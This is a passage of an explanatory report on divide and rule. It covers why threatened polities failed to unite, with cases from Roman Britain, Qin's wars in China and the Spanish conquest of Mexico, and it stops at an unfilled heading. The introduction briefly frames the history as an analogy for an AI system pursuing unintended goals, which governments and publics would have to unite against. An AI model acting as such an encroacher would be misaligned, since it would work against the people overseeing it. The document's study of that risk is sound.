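# Divide and rule: why neighbours under a common threat failed to unite, and whether people facing advanced AI would do the same

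## What is divide and rule, and what problem does it exploit?

Divide and rule is the practice of gaining or keeping power by exploiting or creating divisions among people who could otherwise resist together. The phrase translates the Latin *divide et impera*; Americans more often say "divide and conquer". Empires, trading companies and settlers have all expanded against several peoples at once. Those peoples have often fought each other, stood aside or joined the newcomers when an alliance might have stopped the expansion.

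The Roman historian Tacitus described how this happens in *Agricola*, his life of his father-in-law, who had commanded the Roman army in Britain. Writing around AD 98, Tacitus said that Rome's greatest advantage against the strong peoples of Britain was that they did not act together. Two or three of them seldom met to ward off a common danger, and so "while they fight singly, all are conquered".

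In this report, an encroacher is a power expanding at the expense of several others, as Rome was in Britain. A threatened polity is any self-governing group, from a village league to an empire, whose independence the encroacher endangers. The old puzzle is why threatened polities so often fail to unite. In a newer version, the encroacher would be an AI system pursuing goals its makers never intended, and today's governments, companies and publics would have to unite against it.

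Tacitus was biased, since he was writing to honour Agricola and got some of his information from him, and he never went to Britain. Still, the book has details that fit his general remark. Agricola took in an Irish king whom a rival faction had driven out, and kept him under a show of friendship until he could make use of him. The Britons did eventually unite, which they had seldom done before. In AD 83, forty years after the emperor Claudius sent in the legions, the peoples of the far north exchanged embassies and treaties and assembled more than 30,000 men on a hillside. They lost, with 10,000 dead against 360 on the Roman side according to A. S. Kline's 2015 translation, *The Life of Julius Agricola*, though these figures come from the winners and deserve some suspicion.

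### Finding a quarrel or starting one

An encroacher can exploit an existing quarrel or start one. In Britain, Rome found the quarrels already there. According to Tacitus, kings had once ruled the Britons, but chieftains and their factions had since divided them. To show that an encroacher created a division, a historian needs evidence that the groups previously got on or did not think of themselves as separate, and such evidence is much harder to find. People still argue about whether the British created the divisions in India. Some hold that officials set Hindus and Muslims against each other after the rebellion of 1857, others that British rule was possible only because India was already divided.

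A conqueror may not gain by starting a quarrel. The political scientist Brenton Kenkel has modelled a conqueror who wants tribute. According to the politics blog Duck of Minerva, he found that if the population is already divided, the conqueror does best by turning the groups on one another. But the conqueror would generally have done better still with a united population, presumably because people who are busy fighting each other have less to hand over. Kenkel calls divide and conquer a "second best strategy". These results only cover collecting tribute, though, and an encroacher who could still lose the war has a separate reason to want its opponents divided.

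Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2010), in *Divide and Conquer*, complain that writers in law, history and politics use the maxim loosely, for several related ideas that work in different ways. In their more precise version, some players would gain by cooperating, and a third party would lose if they did. So the third party cuts their communications, bribes some of them or penalises those who cooperate. This definition applies no matter who began the quarrel, and it isn't limited to empires. Posner and colleagues also apply it to labour law, antitrust and the settlement of lawsuits.

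### Wedge strategies and indirect rule

Diplomats also split alliances, often without wanting to rule anybody. This is called a wedge strategy, which *Preventing Enemy Coalitions* (Crawford, 2011) defines as a state's attempt to stop a hostile alliance from forming or to break up an existing one. Both defensive and expansionist states use wedge strategies. In the late 1930s, Britain made concessions to Italy in the hope of facing one fewer enemy. In 1939, Germany courted the Soviet Union so that its opponents would lack an ally in the east.

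The aims of a wedge strategy can be modest. Lee (2022) reports in *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies* that Crawford, speaking at a 2022 panel held by the American research organisation CNA, told would-be dividers to decide whether they wanted to win the target over, neutralise it or only bring it back to a middle position. Crawford added that the less ambitious goal sometimes works better. The target keeps its independence in all three cases. But an expansionist may use a wedge to begin a conquest, and wedge strategy is then the same as divide and rule.

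Indirect rule comes after conquest. Burbank and Cooper (2020), in *The Empire Effect*, describe it as governing through the elites of conquered communities, and say that European empires in Africa hesitated between this and trying to assimilate their subjects. Rome practised it in Britain, where it gave several British states to a local king, Cogidumnus, who stayed loyal into Tacitus's lifetime. Tacitus remarks that the Romans had long counted kings among their "instruments of dominion". According to *An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule* (2011), the stronger party in such an arrangement has to decide how much authority to delegate to the weaker one.

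An empire could in principle rule indirectly without dividing anyone, but a government that works through twenty local kings does not want them to combine. Nexon and Wright (2007), in *What's at Stake in the American Empire Debate*, treat rule through intermediaries as part of what defines an empire. They argue that within empires, divide and rule replaces the balance of power, the process by which independent states check a dominant one. The relations that matter are those between the imperial authorities, their local intermediaries and everyone else on the periphery, rather than those between states.

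### Why a shared defence is hard

Suppose ten villages share a valley, and raiders come through its one pass every autumn. A village that sends men to guard the pass loses three sacks of grain, because those men are not harvesting. For every village that sends men, the raiders take one sack less from each of the ten. If all ten villages send men, each saves ten sacks and loses three, so each ends up seven sacks better off than if nobody had gone.

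A village that keeps its men at home loses one sack of protection but saves three sacks of harvest, so it gains two sacks however many of the other nine send their men to the pass. All ten therefore keep their men at home, and each ends up seven sacks worse off than if all ten had sent them.

In a collective-action problem like this one, a group would gain by acting together, but each member has reason not to do its part. Free-riding means leaving a shared defence to others while still benefiting from it. The problem arises even though everyone in the valley understands the situation and nobody likes the raiders.

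The difficulty changes if the pass is so wide that it takes all ten contingents to hold it. A village that marches still gains seven sacks if all the others march, but it loses three if even one of them fails to appear. It no longer gains by free-riding, since staying at home lets the raiders in. But it may still stay at home if it doubts that the others will march, because it should march only if it puts the chance of all nine turning up above three in ten. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Posner and colleagues see both difficulties as a tension between what would be good for the group and what each member wants privately, which may be a quick gain or just safety.

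Scholars of international relations have names for the ways a threatened state can respond. Balancing means allying with others against the most threatening power, as a village does when it marches to the pass. Bandwagoning means joining the threatening power, for safety or for gain, as a village would if it let the raiders in and showed them the road to the next village. Buck-passing means staying out in the hope that another state will do the fighting, and is more or less free-riding in wartime. Hiding means trying to avoid notice until the war is over. Crawford lists bandwagoning, buck-passing and hiding among the things an expansionist tries to induce in states that might otherwise balance.

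### Four explanations, and a way to tell them apart

All of those words describe what a polity did, not why. There are four common explanations. One is older rivalry, where the polity thinks a neighbour is a worse enemy than the encroacher. Another is bidding for favour, where polities compete for the land, arms, trade or offices that the encroacher can give. The other two, free-riding and distrust, already appeared in the valley example. A distrustful polity would fight alongside the others but doubts that they will fight alongside it.

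Distrust and rivalry look alike from a distance, because in either case the men did not march. Asking what the polity would have done if it had been certain that all the others would fight separates what people want from what they expect. A chapter in W. W. Norton's international politics textbook *Interactions* says that the parties to one political showdown might have chosen differently had they been certain how it would end, although their underlying interests were the same. Distrust depends on expectations in this way, but rivalry mostly does not.

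| Explanation | If it were certain that the others would fight | What might bring it in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older rivalry | Stays out, or attacks the rival while the rival's army is away | A settlement with the rival, or an encroacher who has plainly become the worse enemy |
| Bidding for favour | Depends on the offer | A better offer from the allies |
| Free-riding | Stays out, with an easier mind | Some way of making it pay its share |
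| Distrust | Fights | Believable evidence that the others are coming |

The row on bidding for favour has no single answer. If the other nine villages are certain to go to the pass, the raiders are more likely to fail, so their promises are worth little. But the tenth village's desertion is also worth more to the raiders, so they may offer more for it. Which effect is stronger will vary from case to case.

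No council ever had this kind of certainty, so the test is a thought experiment, but historians can sometimes find behaviour close to it. If a polity joined as soon as its neighbours had visibly committed themselves, that suggests distrust had held it back. If it watched them fight and still held back, distrust is a poor explanation. The causes also mix, since an old war with a neighbour is a reason both to hate that neighbour and to doubt its word.

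### Was there one side to divide?

So far the villages have all known that they live in one valley and face the same raiders. Real peoples under threat often did not see themselves as neighbours with a common enemy. "The Britons" was a Roman name for everyone on the island, and Tacitus guessed that the Caledonians had come from Germany, the Silures of south Wales from Spain and the people nearest the Channel from Gaul. To a Caledonian chieftain, the Silures may have been as foreign as the Romans were. When the northern peoples did unite, Agricola marched against them with an army that included Britons whose loyalty he had tested over years of peace.

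The terms "the Greeks" and "the natives" need the same care. Later writers use them to group together everyone an encroacher attacked or conquered, and the group then appears to have failed to unite. But some of these people had gained from the encroacher's arrival, and it is odd to say they failed at a resistance they never wanted. When we call them disunited, we are partly judging in hindsight, knowing who lost.

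We also know in hindsight what the encroacher wanted, but people at the time usually did not. Che, Huang and Lim (2026), in *First They Came for the Others*, build a theory on this uncertainty. They accept that conflicting interests, free-riding and coordination failures matter, but think these explanations leave out a bystander's uncertainty about whether she is a target. In their model, an attacker strikes one victim while a second potential victim watches. The second sees whether the first fights back and can then join in. Fighting together is better for both than surrender, and surrender is better than fighting alone. If both know that the bystander is next, they always resist together, because the first victim fights back expecting the bystander to join.

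Some invented numbers show where this fails. Suppose a defender loses 100 if conquered and 10 by fighting, and the attacker beats a lone defender 95 per cent of the time but two together only 30 per cent of the time. A bystander who joins the fight then loses 40 on average (30 per cent of 100, plus 10). If she stays out, her average loss is 100 multiplied by the chance that she is next. She therefore stays out if she thinks that chance is below 40 per cent. The first victim then surrenders, because it would lose 105 on average by fighting alone and only 100 by surrendering. The attacker can then take the second victim as well.

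Che and colleagues find that the more costly or unthinkable an attack is, the more easily it can divide the victims, because a bystander who sees it happen anyway assumes the attacker had a special reason.

This bystander fits no row of the table. She stays out even when she can see her neighbour fighting, so distrust doesn't explain her choice. She isn't free-riding either, because she doesn't believe she needs the defence. She would need evidence about the encroacher, not about her neighbours, to join the fight. Che and colleagues have in mind cases such as Munich in 1938, where Hitler presented the Sudetenland as a limited grievance about ethnic Germans, and post-war Hungary, where the Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi removed his opponents one group at a time. Rákosi called this "salami tactics", and each remaining group had some reason to hope that he would stop before reaching it.

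## How often have threatened states united against a common danger?

Tacitus thought that peoples facing the same conqueror seldom combine. Many modern scholars of international relations have expected the opposite. According to balance-of-power theory, when one state grows strong enough to dominate all the rest, the others ally and arm themselves until they stop it. If the theory is right, hegemons, the states that do dominate all the rest, should be rare.

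Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, gave balance-of-power theory its best-known modern form. He assumed that states want to survive and have no government above them to call on for help. A state should therefore worry about any neighbour that could one day conquer everybody, and join the weaker side before that happens. Waltz wrote that in international politics "success leads to failure" (quoted in Randall Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit*, 1994), because too much power in one place provokes opposition. Stephen Walt later amended the theory, arguing that states balance against threats rather than against power as such. He applied it again in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* (2026), writing that nobody should be surprised at how the world was reacting to Donald Trump's threats.

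Balance-of-power theorists usually predict both that threatened states will try to combine and that no hegemon will emerge. Either prediction could be right without the other. States may ally promptly and still lose, and a would-be hegemon may fail without much of an alliance against it, because it runs out of money or can't hold what it has taken.

### Eight studies outside modern Europe

Theorists developed balance-of-power theory from the history of modern Europe, where no one conquered the whole continent for long. That history can't show whether the theory holds elsewhere. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) looked at other places, and the full case studies are in a companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007).

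The book's eight studies cover Assyria and its neighbours from 900 to 600 BCE, the Greek city-states and Persia, the Greek world when Rome arrived around 200 BCE, Rome itself, northern India up to 232 BCE, China up to 221 BCE, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

To classify each case, Kaufman and colleagues ask how much of a region was under one state's hegemony, which they define as effective control over another state's foreign policy. They count a region as hierarchical if one state dominated most of it, so Rome qualifies even though the Picts and the Parthians stayed outside its control.

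They count an alliance as balancing only if its aim was to check the potential hegemon. A state that allied with the potential hegemon against a local rival was bandwagoning, even if its ruler saw the alliance as protection. A state could also balance without allies by strengthening itself, for example by copying the leading state's weapons and institutions.

In these cases, Kaufman and colleagues write, the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". They could have rejected the theory on that ground alone, but they also examined what the states did, because threatened states might have balanced as Waltz expected and still been overwhelmed. They conclude that evidence from outside Europe contradicts much of the conventional wisdom about the balance of power. The political scientist Daniel Nexon, who reviewed four books on the subject, came to a similar view in Duck of Minerva's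 *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory*. He thought the strong versions of the theory were finished. A weak version might survive, but only by separating the pressures Waltz described from the results he predicted.

Eight is a small sample, though, and the choice of cases probably makes hegemony look more common than it was. People remember Assyria, Rome and Qin partly because they won. A region where a dozen small states held each other off for five centuries produces no famous empire, so scholars are less likely to study it. The eight studies are good evidence that balancing often fails, but we can't use them to estimate how often.

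Kaufman and colleagues attribute the failure to unite partly to the familiar problems of older rivalry, bidding for favour and free-riding. They add that threatened states may not know which power to fear. If several states are expanding at once, an alliance against one of them helps the others. Distance makes this worse, since a ruler may sensibly side with a strong, distant state against a slightly weaker neighbour, and so help the stronger state remove its main opponent.

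### Qin and its six rivals

In the fourth century BCE, seven large states were competing in China. By 221 BCE Qin, the westernmost, had conquered the other six: Chu, Han, Qi, Wei, Yan and Zhao. The political scientist Victoria Tin-bor Hui traced how it did so in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), and she later wrote the China chapter of the companion book.

For about three centuries before Qin's rise, Chinese states balanced against threats much as Waltz would have predicted. An alliance led by Qi checked the southern state of Chu in 656 BCE, and the state of Jin checked it again in 632. When Wei attacked Zhao and then Han in the middle of the fourth century BCE, Qi intervened both times and defeated Wei. In *Balancing in Ancient China*, the scholar Qi Haixia therefore asks why the other states balanced successfully against Wei and Qi but not against Qin.

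By Hui's count, Qin started only 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers between 656 and 357 BCE. Then, in a series of reforms, its rulers gave land to every registered man, taxed nearly everything above subsistence, introduced universal conscription and replaced nobles with officials chosen on merit. Between 356 and 221 BCE, Qin started 51 of the 95 wars involving great powers.

In the 330s and 320s BC, diplomats began promoting an alliance of the weaker states against Qin. The Chinese called this *hezong*, or joining vertically, because it would run from north to south. Qin, in the west, responded with *lianheng*, or linking horizontally, which meant making separate deals with states further east. The strategist Zhang Yi assured Qin's king that the vertical alliance was impractical, since even "blood brothers fight over money".

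Zhang Yi was mostly right. The six rivals attacked one another in 27 of the 95 wars, and Hui thinks this understates the fighting because she left out wars between states that had already lost their great-power status. Qin often invaded a state while it was busy with a neighbour. Qin fought 51 wars of expansion, but other states responded with an alliance only eight times. Qin defeated or dissolved five of these alliances. The other three defeated Qin, but not badly enough to stop it.

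Three wins in eight is still far better than Qin's enemies usually managed. Qin won 47 of the 51 great-power wars it started, and three of the five in which it was the target. These numbers are small, and states may have been more willing to join an alliance when Qin already looked beatable. But the numbers suggest that the vertical alliance was a sound military idea, and that the hard part was forming one and keeping it together.

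In 312 BCE, Chu and Qi were the two strongest states in China and were allied with each other. Qin offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory if he would break with Qi. (A *li* was about half a kilometre, and historians disagree about whether the figure was a length or an area.) The king accepted, but Qin handed over only six *li*. Furious, the king launched two badly planned campaigns of revenge. Qi did not intervene as Qin defeated him, and Chu lost 600 *li* and two cities.

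Greed was only part of the problem, because for a long time it wasn't clear that Qin was the main danger. Qi had taken over from Wei as the leading state in 341 BCE, and Qin did not catch up with it until 288. Qin then turned the enthusiasm for vertical alliances against Qi, and in 284 an alliance crushed it. The alliance succeeded in balancing against Qi, but it also removed one of the few states that could have held Qin back. Similarly, when Qi stopped Wei from swallowing its neighbours in 341, Qin promptly invaded the weakened Wei.

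Hui argues that after 284 it was clear to everyone that Qin was the danger. By then most of the other states had lost too much to do much about it. Zhao was an exception, having reformed its army in 307 and built a strong cavalry, but it used this strength to conquer a smaller neighbour and expand on its northern frontier. In 279 Qin was planning a massive invasion of Chu and asked Zhao for peace to avoid an attack from behind. Zhao agreed, and Qin seized the western half of Chu.

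Zhao seems to have preferred its own conquests and a quiet border with Qin. Distrust is a poor explanation for its choice, because Qin was about to invade Chu and Zhao could be fairly sure that somebody else would be fighting. The border stayed quiet until Qin attacked Zhao in 262. Zhao's army held out for two years. Qin then bribed senior officials at Zhao's court to have the army's capable commander dismissed, and Zhao suffered a crushing defeat in 260.

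By 257 Qin held about half the territory in the system, and Hui reckons that the other six states together could no longer match it. But ten years later an alliance beat Qin and drove its army back to the Yellow River. It was the only alliance against Qin with a single commander, a general from Wei. Qin paid officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king of Wei dismissed him, the alliance broke up, and no later one was effective.

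The philosopher Han Fei lived through these decades and saw no good choice for the smaller states. Those that made deals with Qin gave up land each time until they had none left, while those that joined the vertical alliance wore out their armies rescuing neighbours that were already close to collapse. Han and Wei eventually ceded territory without a fight.

Qin began its final conquests in 236 BCE. Its strategist Li Si advised speed, in case the others recovered and formed another alliance, and Qin sent bribes along with its armies. Each of the other six states fought alone. Han fell in 230, Zhao in 228, Wei in 225, Chu in 223, Yan in 222 and Qi in 221. Several had mobilised everyone they could, including women and teenagers.

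### Why Europe looks different

Europe between 1495 and 1815 also had ambitious states and frequent wars, but it never became a single empire. Hui thinks bad administration explains a good deal of this, whereas believers in the balance of power would credit alliances. The kings of France and the Habsburgs, the dynasty that ruled Spain and Austria, hired mercenaries, borrowed at ruinous rates and sold public offices. Their soldiers were often unpaid and mutinied as a result, and the rulers could rarely hold on to what they conquered. Qin, by contrast, had conscripts, tax collectors and local officials who could turn a conquered state into another province.

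If Hui is right, we can tell little about whether European states united from the fact that many survived, so we have to look at their alliances. The political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson have examined the alliances of the last five centuries in a series of studies that began in 2005. *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson, 2007) sums up the earlier findings: great powers systematically balanced against Europe's leading land power when it was approaching hegemony, but not when it was weaker.

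This supports Waltz, with a restriction. European states did combine against the strongest army on the continent, but only once it had become very strong. States that wait this long need to be confident that they can still beat the encroacher when the alliance forms. The European great powers usually still won, but Qin's rivals were conquered.

In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) compared alliances in Europe with alliances in the wider maritime world. They found that great powers balanced against the leading sea power much less often than against the leading land power in Europe. As naval power became more concentrated, alliances against the leading sea power became fewer and smaller. Great powers allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and the alliances with it were larger.

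Levy and Thompson argue that this happened because sea powers threatened other great powers less than land powers did. A state with a dominant army can take its neighbour's capital, while a state with a dominant navy mostly wants markets and is less interested in seizing land from other great powers. So a European government could tolerate British naval dominance, and might welcome British help against whichever state had the largest army.

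This finding covers only other great powers, but the Dutch and the British took a great deal of land in Asia from rulers whom Levy and Thompson would not count as great powers. To a prince in Java or Bengal, the leading sea power could be as dangerous as Qin was to Zhao. The finding that great powers saw little reason to unite against Britain doesn't show whether the people Britain was conquering had reason to unite, or tried to.

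Levy and Thompson think their European result depended on particular arrangements there and probably does not carry over to other systems. That fits rather well with what Wohlforth and his colleagues found elsewhere.

### Does it matter how many states resist?

In *Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory* (1994), an attack on Waltz and his followers, the historian Paul Schroeder argued that even in Europe, states facing a dangerous power often hid or bandwagoned (joined the stronger side). Some tried to settle the dispute by agreement. They often balanced against the power only after everything else had failed. Schroeder later added that resistance could be futile and make matters worse. Hui cites his example of Denmark and Norway, which did not balance against Hitler in 1939 and 1940.

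Realists, as scholars in Waltz's tradition are called, reply that what matters is whether the rising power became more or less secure, not how many states took each side. In *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (2011), Davide Fiammenghi compares counting states to judging a firm by the number of goods it sells instead of by its profits. In 1809 Austria fought Napoleon almost alone while many smaller states sided with France, but Denmark or Saxony could do little to make France safe, and Austria could do a lot to endanger it.

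Fiammenghi describes the relationship between a state's power and its security as a curve. At first, a state that gains power becomes safer, because it can deter enemies and attract allies. Beyond a certain point, more power makes it less safe, because its allies grow nervous and leave, and neutral states join its enemies. Germany was much stronger in 1905 than it had been in 1887 under Bismarck, but less secure. If the state keeps growing, it may become too strong for any coalition to defeat. The other states then give up and side with it, and it becomes safe again.

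The reply does answer whether a rising power will meet dangerous resistance, since two large opponents can be enough and a small state like Saxony makes little difference. But it doesn't show that threatened states generally unite, which is the claim Schroeder disputed. It is also little comfort to the threatened states, because even if a few great powers defeat the hegemon, it may already have conquered a number of the small states that hid.

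The upper threshold fits the last years of Qin's rivals, but their victory in 247 BCE suggests that it is hard to locate in advance. It could also be used to explain any outcome, since one can say the hegemon was below the threshold whenever states balance and above it whenever they submit. Fiammenghi himself complains that realists can already find some version of their theory to fit either result.

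### What the counts leave out

Some of the most successful balancing may never appear in a list of wars and alliances, because the would-be attacker was deterred. Levy, whom Hui quotes, says that expansionist states are either beaten by a coalition or deterred because they expect one. Studies of wars that did happen will therefore tend to make balancing look less effective than it was.

Gaps in the records also bias the evidence, because conquered states often lost their archives. According to the Han dynasty historian Sima Qian, Li Si proposed in 213 BCE that Qin burn the official histories of every state except its own. We know about the eight allied responses to Qin, but not how many other alliances got no further than envoys and promises. The problem is much worse for peoples without written records, who made up a large share of those whom empires and settlers encroached upon. The counts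 also favour large states, because Levy and Thompson studied great powers, as did Hui when she counted China's wars.

The answer also depends on which state is counted as the threat. Kaufman and colleagues choose the most powerful state in the system, even if a particular neighbour feared another state more. This is a sensible rule if the question is whether states prevent hegemony, but applying it can depend on facts that were unclear at the time. For example, the states that joined Qin's side against Qi in 284 BCE were balancing if Qi was still the strongest state, but bandwagoning with the future conqueror of China if Qin had already overtaken it. By Hui's account, Qin had caught up with Qi only four years earlier, and probably no one in those courts could have said which state was ahead.

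## Why did old enemies seem more dangerous than the encroacher?

A council can only decide whom to fear from what it knows. It knows a good deal about a neighbour who has raided its people for generations, including how many men he can raise and which promises he has broken. It knows roughly how many strangers landed last month and what their weapons do, but not how many more are coming, which may matter most.

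Suppose the council sees an even chance that its neighbour will conquer it within a generation, and counts such a conquest as a loss of 60. It counts conquest by the strangers as worse, say a loss of 100, because nobody knows how they would rule. The expected loss from the neighbour is then 30, so the strangers seem less dangerous as long as the council puts their chance of conquering it below 30 per cent. It probably would, since they are a few hundred hungry men a long way from home.

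Such a council may be wrong, but it has noticed the strangers and thought about them. Other polities don't see that the strangers threaten them at all. The distinction matters because a warning can help people who haven't seen the danger, but may do nothing for people who have seen it and still think their neighbour is worse. Two cases from the Spanish conquest of Mexico and one from New England show the difference. In New England, a native leader told his neighbours plainly what the encroacher would do to them.

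### Tlaxcala and the Spaniards

In 1519 the strongest power in central Mexico was the Triple Alliance, now usually called the Aztec Empire. Its leading city was Tenochtitlan, on the site of today's Mexico City, and the people who lived there were the Mexica. Tlaxcala, a confederacy of four small kingdoms some 100 kilometres to the east, had never submitted to the Mexica, although their allies almost surrounded it (Declercq 2019, *México Tlaxcala*). According to Indigenous Mexico's *Indigenous Tlaxcala*, the Tlaxcalans had no salt and no cotton for clothes, and by the time the Spaniards came they were thoroughly sick of the war.

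Hernán Cortés reached Tlaxcala's border that September with roughly 300 Spaniards and some Totonacs, a people who paid tribute to the Mexica. The Tlaxcalans fought him at first. According to Hassig's *Xicotencatl*, a study of the Tlaxcalan general of that name, they put a small, weak-looking party in the Spaniards' path and hid a much larger force behind it. The Spaniards gave chase and ran into the ambush. Hassig suspects Tlaxcala's four kings disagreed about the strangers and wanted to see what the Spaniards would do.

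Several battles followed, including a night attack by 10,000 warriors. Spanish guns, crossbows and horsemen broke up the Tlaxcalan formations each time, but Cortés was losing men he could not replace. By the end, more than 45 Spaniards were dead. About 250 were left, not all of them fit, with about ten wounded horses and very little food. Hassig thinks Cortés was bound to lose if the fighting continued.

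Tlaxcala's rulers ordered their general, Xicotencatl the Younger, four times to stop attacking the Spaniards. When he still refused, they told the army to ignore him. The soldiers from one of Tlaxcala's four kingdoms and from the allied city of Huexotzinco went home, which left Xicotencatl with too few men to go on. On 23 September the Spaniards entered Tlaxcala as allies.

The rulers had therefore seen what the Spaniards could do, and their own army had suffered heavy losses. Hassig argues that this made the Spaniards attractive as allies. Armies in the region tried to win by breaking the enemy's line. This was hard when both sides had the same weapons, but the Spaniards could do it with a handful of horsemen. If the Tlaxcalans added a few hundred Spaniards to their own large army, they might finally beat the Mexica.

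Tlaxcala also had internal quarrels, and Hassig thinks they mattered more than the Spaniards did. Two of the four kings held most of the power. Maxixcatl had the main market, and Xicotencatl the Elder, who was old and blind, had the army, which his son commanded. If the son destroyed the Spaniards, his family would gain power at Maxixcatl's expense, so Maxixcatl had a personal reason to want peace. Juárez (2020), in *La que pudo haber sido traición*, also reports that most of the main lordships agreed to the alliance against the wishes of some of the lords' sons, who then had to march to Tenochtitlan as guides.

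The Tlaxcalans may soon have used their new Spanish allies against Cholula, a city one day's march away that had left them for the Mexica only a year or two earlier. In October Cortés went there, though it was off the road to Tenochtitlan, gathered its nobles in a courtyard and killed them. Spanish writers said he had discovered a plot, with a Mexica army hidden nearby. Hassig finds no evidence of such an army and doubts that the Mexica could have sent one in time. He thinks the Tlaxcalans steered Cortés to Cholula to test his loyalty. The killings also rid them of a hostile government next door. This is inference, since the only first-hand accounts are Spanish, but it would explain the detour.

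### A second chance to refuse

Inexperience could explain the alliance of 1519 much more easily than the decision Tlaxcala's kings made the following summer. By then Cortés had entered Tenochtitlan, seized its ruler Moctezuma and governed through him for months, until the Mexica rose and drove the Spaniards out. More than 865 Spaniards and 1,000 Tlaxcalans had died. The surviving Spaniards struggled back to Tlaxcala without knowing how its people would receive them, and the Tlaxcalans could probably have killed them.

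Xicotencatl the Younger spoke against renewing the alliance. Some historians believe that the Mexica had offered to share their empire with Tlaxcala if it changed sides. The kings stayed with Cortés but demanded more in return, including lordship over the cities of Huexotzinco, Cholula and Tepeyacac. Vázquez (2020), in *La alianza hispano-tlaxcalteca*, argues that if there was ever a true alliance, it began at this point, when each side knew the other and what it could gain.

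The Tlaxcalan kings had thought about what would follow the war, since they bargained over who would rule which city afterwards. They seem to have expected the Spaniards to be one more power in the region, dangerous but open to bargains, which they could hold to its word. They had some evidence against this. A second Spanish expedition, larger than the first, had landed that spring to arrest Cortés, which showed that more Spaniards could come. But the Mexica had just shown that Spaniards could be beaten. If the kings had changed sides and the Mexica had won, Tlaxcala would have been as encircled as before, with no outside help.

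When Cortés was ready to besiege Tenochtitlan in the spring of 1521, he had about 900 Spaniards. Tlaxcala sent a reported 60,000 men, and a second force included troops from Huexotzinco and Cholula. Even if the chroniclers exaggerated the size of the Tlaxcalan army sixfold, it outnumbered the Spaniards by more than ten to one. Tlaxcalan workers had also cut and shaped the timber for the thirteen ships that Cortés used to control the lake around the city. A faction from Tetzcoco, one of the Triple Alliance's own cities, joined the attackers too.

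Shortly before the siege, Cortés had Xicotencatl the Younger hanged for desertion. After independence, Mexicans made the general a hero of resistance to Spain, but Hassig doubts that this was what he was fighting for. Maxixcatl had died of smallpox in December 1520, and his successor was a boy of twelve or thirteen. For about four months Xicotencatl had his best opportunity yet to break the alliance, but there is no record that he tried. Hassig concludes that he had wanted to be first in Tlaxcala, and that there were "no Indian versus Spanish interests at that time". Xicotencatl's apparent inaction is some evidence for this view, but a man who thought the Spaniards dangerous might also have judged, by early 1521, that it was too late to turn on them.

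### What Tlaxcala kept and lost

Tlaxcala never got the three cities, but it was treated better than most of its neighbours. In 1535 the Spanish Crown promised to keep it under direct royal rule and never to grant it to a private Spaniard, and its nobles went on running local affairs through their own town council. Tlaxcalans also fought beside the Spaniards in later conquests. They sent King Philip II the *Lienzo de Tlaxcala*, a painted record of their part in the taking of Tenochtitlan, Michoacán and Guatemala, presumably to remind him of their service. Cossich and Jaramillo (2020) discuss the painting in *El regreso del ejército aliado*.

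They still lost their independence. They owed the Crown tribute in maize, and over the next century epidemics killed most of their population, as happened across Mexico.

Given what the kings knew in 1519, the alliance was probably not a mistake. The Mexica were slowly wearing Tlaxcala down, while the Spaniards had only 250 exhausted men. The kings would have ranked the two threats differently had they known that Spain could keep sending people indefinitely and that disease would do more damage than any army. By 1520 they had only a hint of Spain's capacity to send more people, and neither they nor the Spaniards could have foreseen the damage from disease. The demand for three cities looks like the weaker judgement, because it depended on Cortés or his king keeping a promise after the Mexica were defeated, when Tlaxcala would have nothing left to withhold.

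### The Tarascans refuse the Mexica

The other large state that the Mexica had failed to conquer lay to the west, in Michoacán. Its people were the Purépecha, whom the Spaniards called Tarascans. About forty years before Cortés arrived, the Mexica invaded Michoacán and lost most of their army.

Most of what we know about the Tarascan side comes from the *Relación de Michoacán*, a chronicle that the friar Jerónimo de Alcalá compiled around 1540 from the testimony of Tarascan nobles (Alcalá, 2018). Hotel Mansión Iturbe in Pátzcuaro provides an English version of the passage on the first Mexica embassy (*La Relación de Michoacán*, 2011). Moctezuma sent ten ambassadors. An official stopped them at the border town of Taximaroa, asked what they wanted and sent word to the Tarascan ruler, Zuangua.

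The Mexica gave Zuangua a clearer briefing than most threatened states have received. Their ambassadors described the strangers with their horses and guns, and asked for help. According to the *Relación*, Zuangua sent his own interpreters back with them to look, and the Mexica took these men up a mountain and showed them how two armies could close in on the Spaniards from different sides.

He refused anyway. In the *Relación* he wonders whether the Mexica would sell his soldiers to the newcomers, and says that each people had better die on its own account. He adds that the Mexica deserved their trouble because they had stopped bringing firewood to the temples and honoured their gods only with songs. *The tarascan rivals of Tenochtitlan* (Paredes Martínez, 2023) attributes the refusal to distrust and animosity towards Mexica power.

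The question of what a polity would have done if it had been certain that the others would fight gives an odd answer here, because Zuangua could already be sure that the Mexica would fight the Spaniards whatever happened. He doubted whether they would fight *only* the Spaniards. A long war leaves this kind of doubt behind, and the interpreters on the mountain could not clear it up.

In 1520 smallpox reached Michoacán, probably with Mexica envoys, and Zuangua died of it. When another embassy came to ask for help, his son Tangaxoan had the messengers killed so that they could take their request to his dead father.

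The chronicle may not be fully reliable. By 1540 Alcalá's informants were subjects of Spain, so it was convenient for them to report a past refusal to fight the Spaniards. The dates are also muddled. Paredes Martínez puts Moctezuma's proposal after the Spanish landing of 1519, but the smallpox epidemic came after Moctezuma's death, so his successors must have sent at least one of the embassies.

The Tarascan choice is harder to defend than Tlaxcala's. Nobody was cutting off Michoacán's salt, and its rulers had a detailed account of the Spaniards from people who had fought them. Letting two dangerous powers wear each other down made some sense, and marching an army across the country during an epidemic, beside an old enemy, would have been a serious risk. But by the time Tangaxoan killed the last envoys, the Mexica were pleading for help and could hardly have threatened him. He seems to have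 judged them by the threat they had posed in his father's day. Tenochtitlan fell in August 1521, and a Spanish force entered Michoacán the next year. With no strong neighbour left to ally with, Tangaxoan submitted with little resistance, and the Spaniards executed him in 1530.

### Miantonomi's warning

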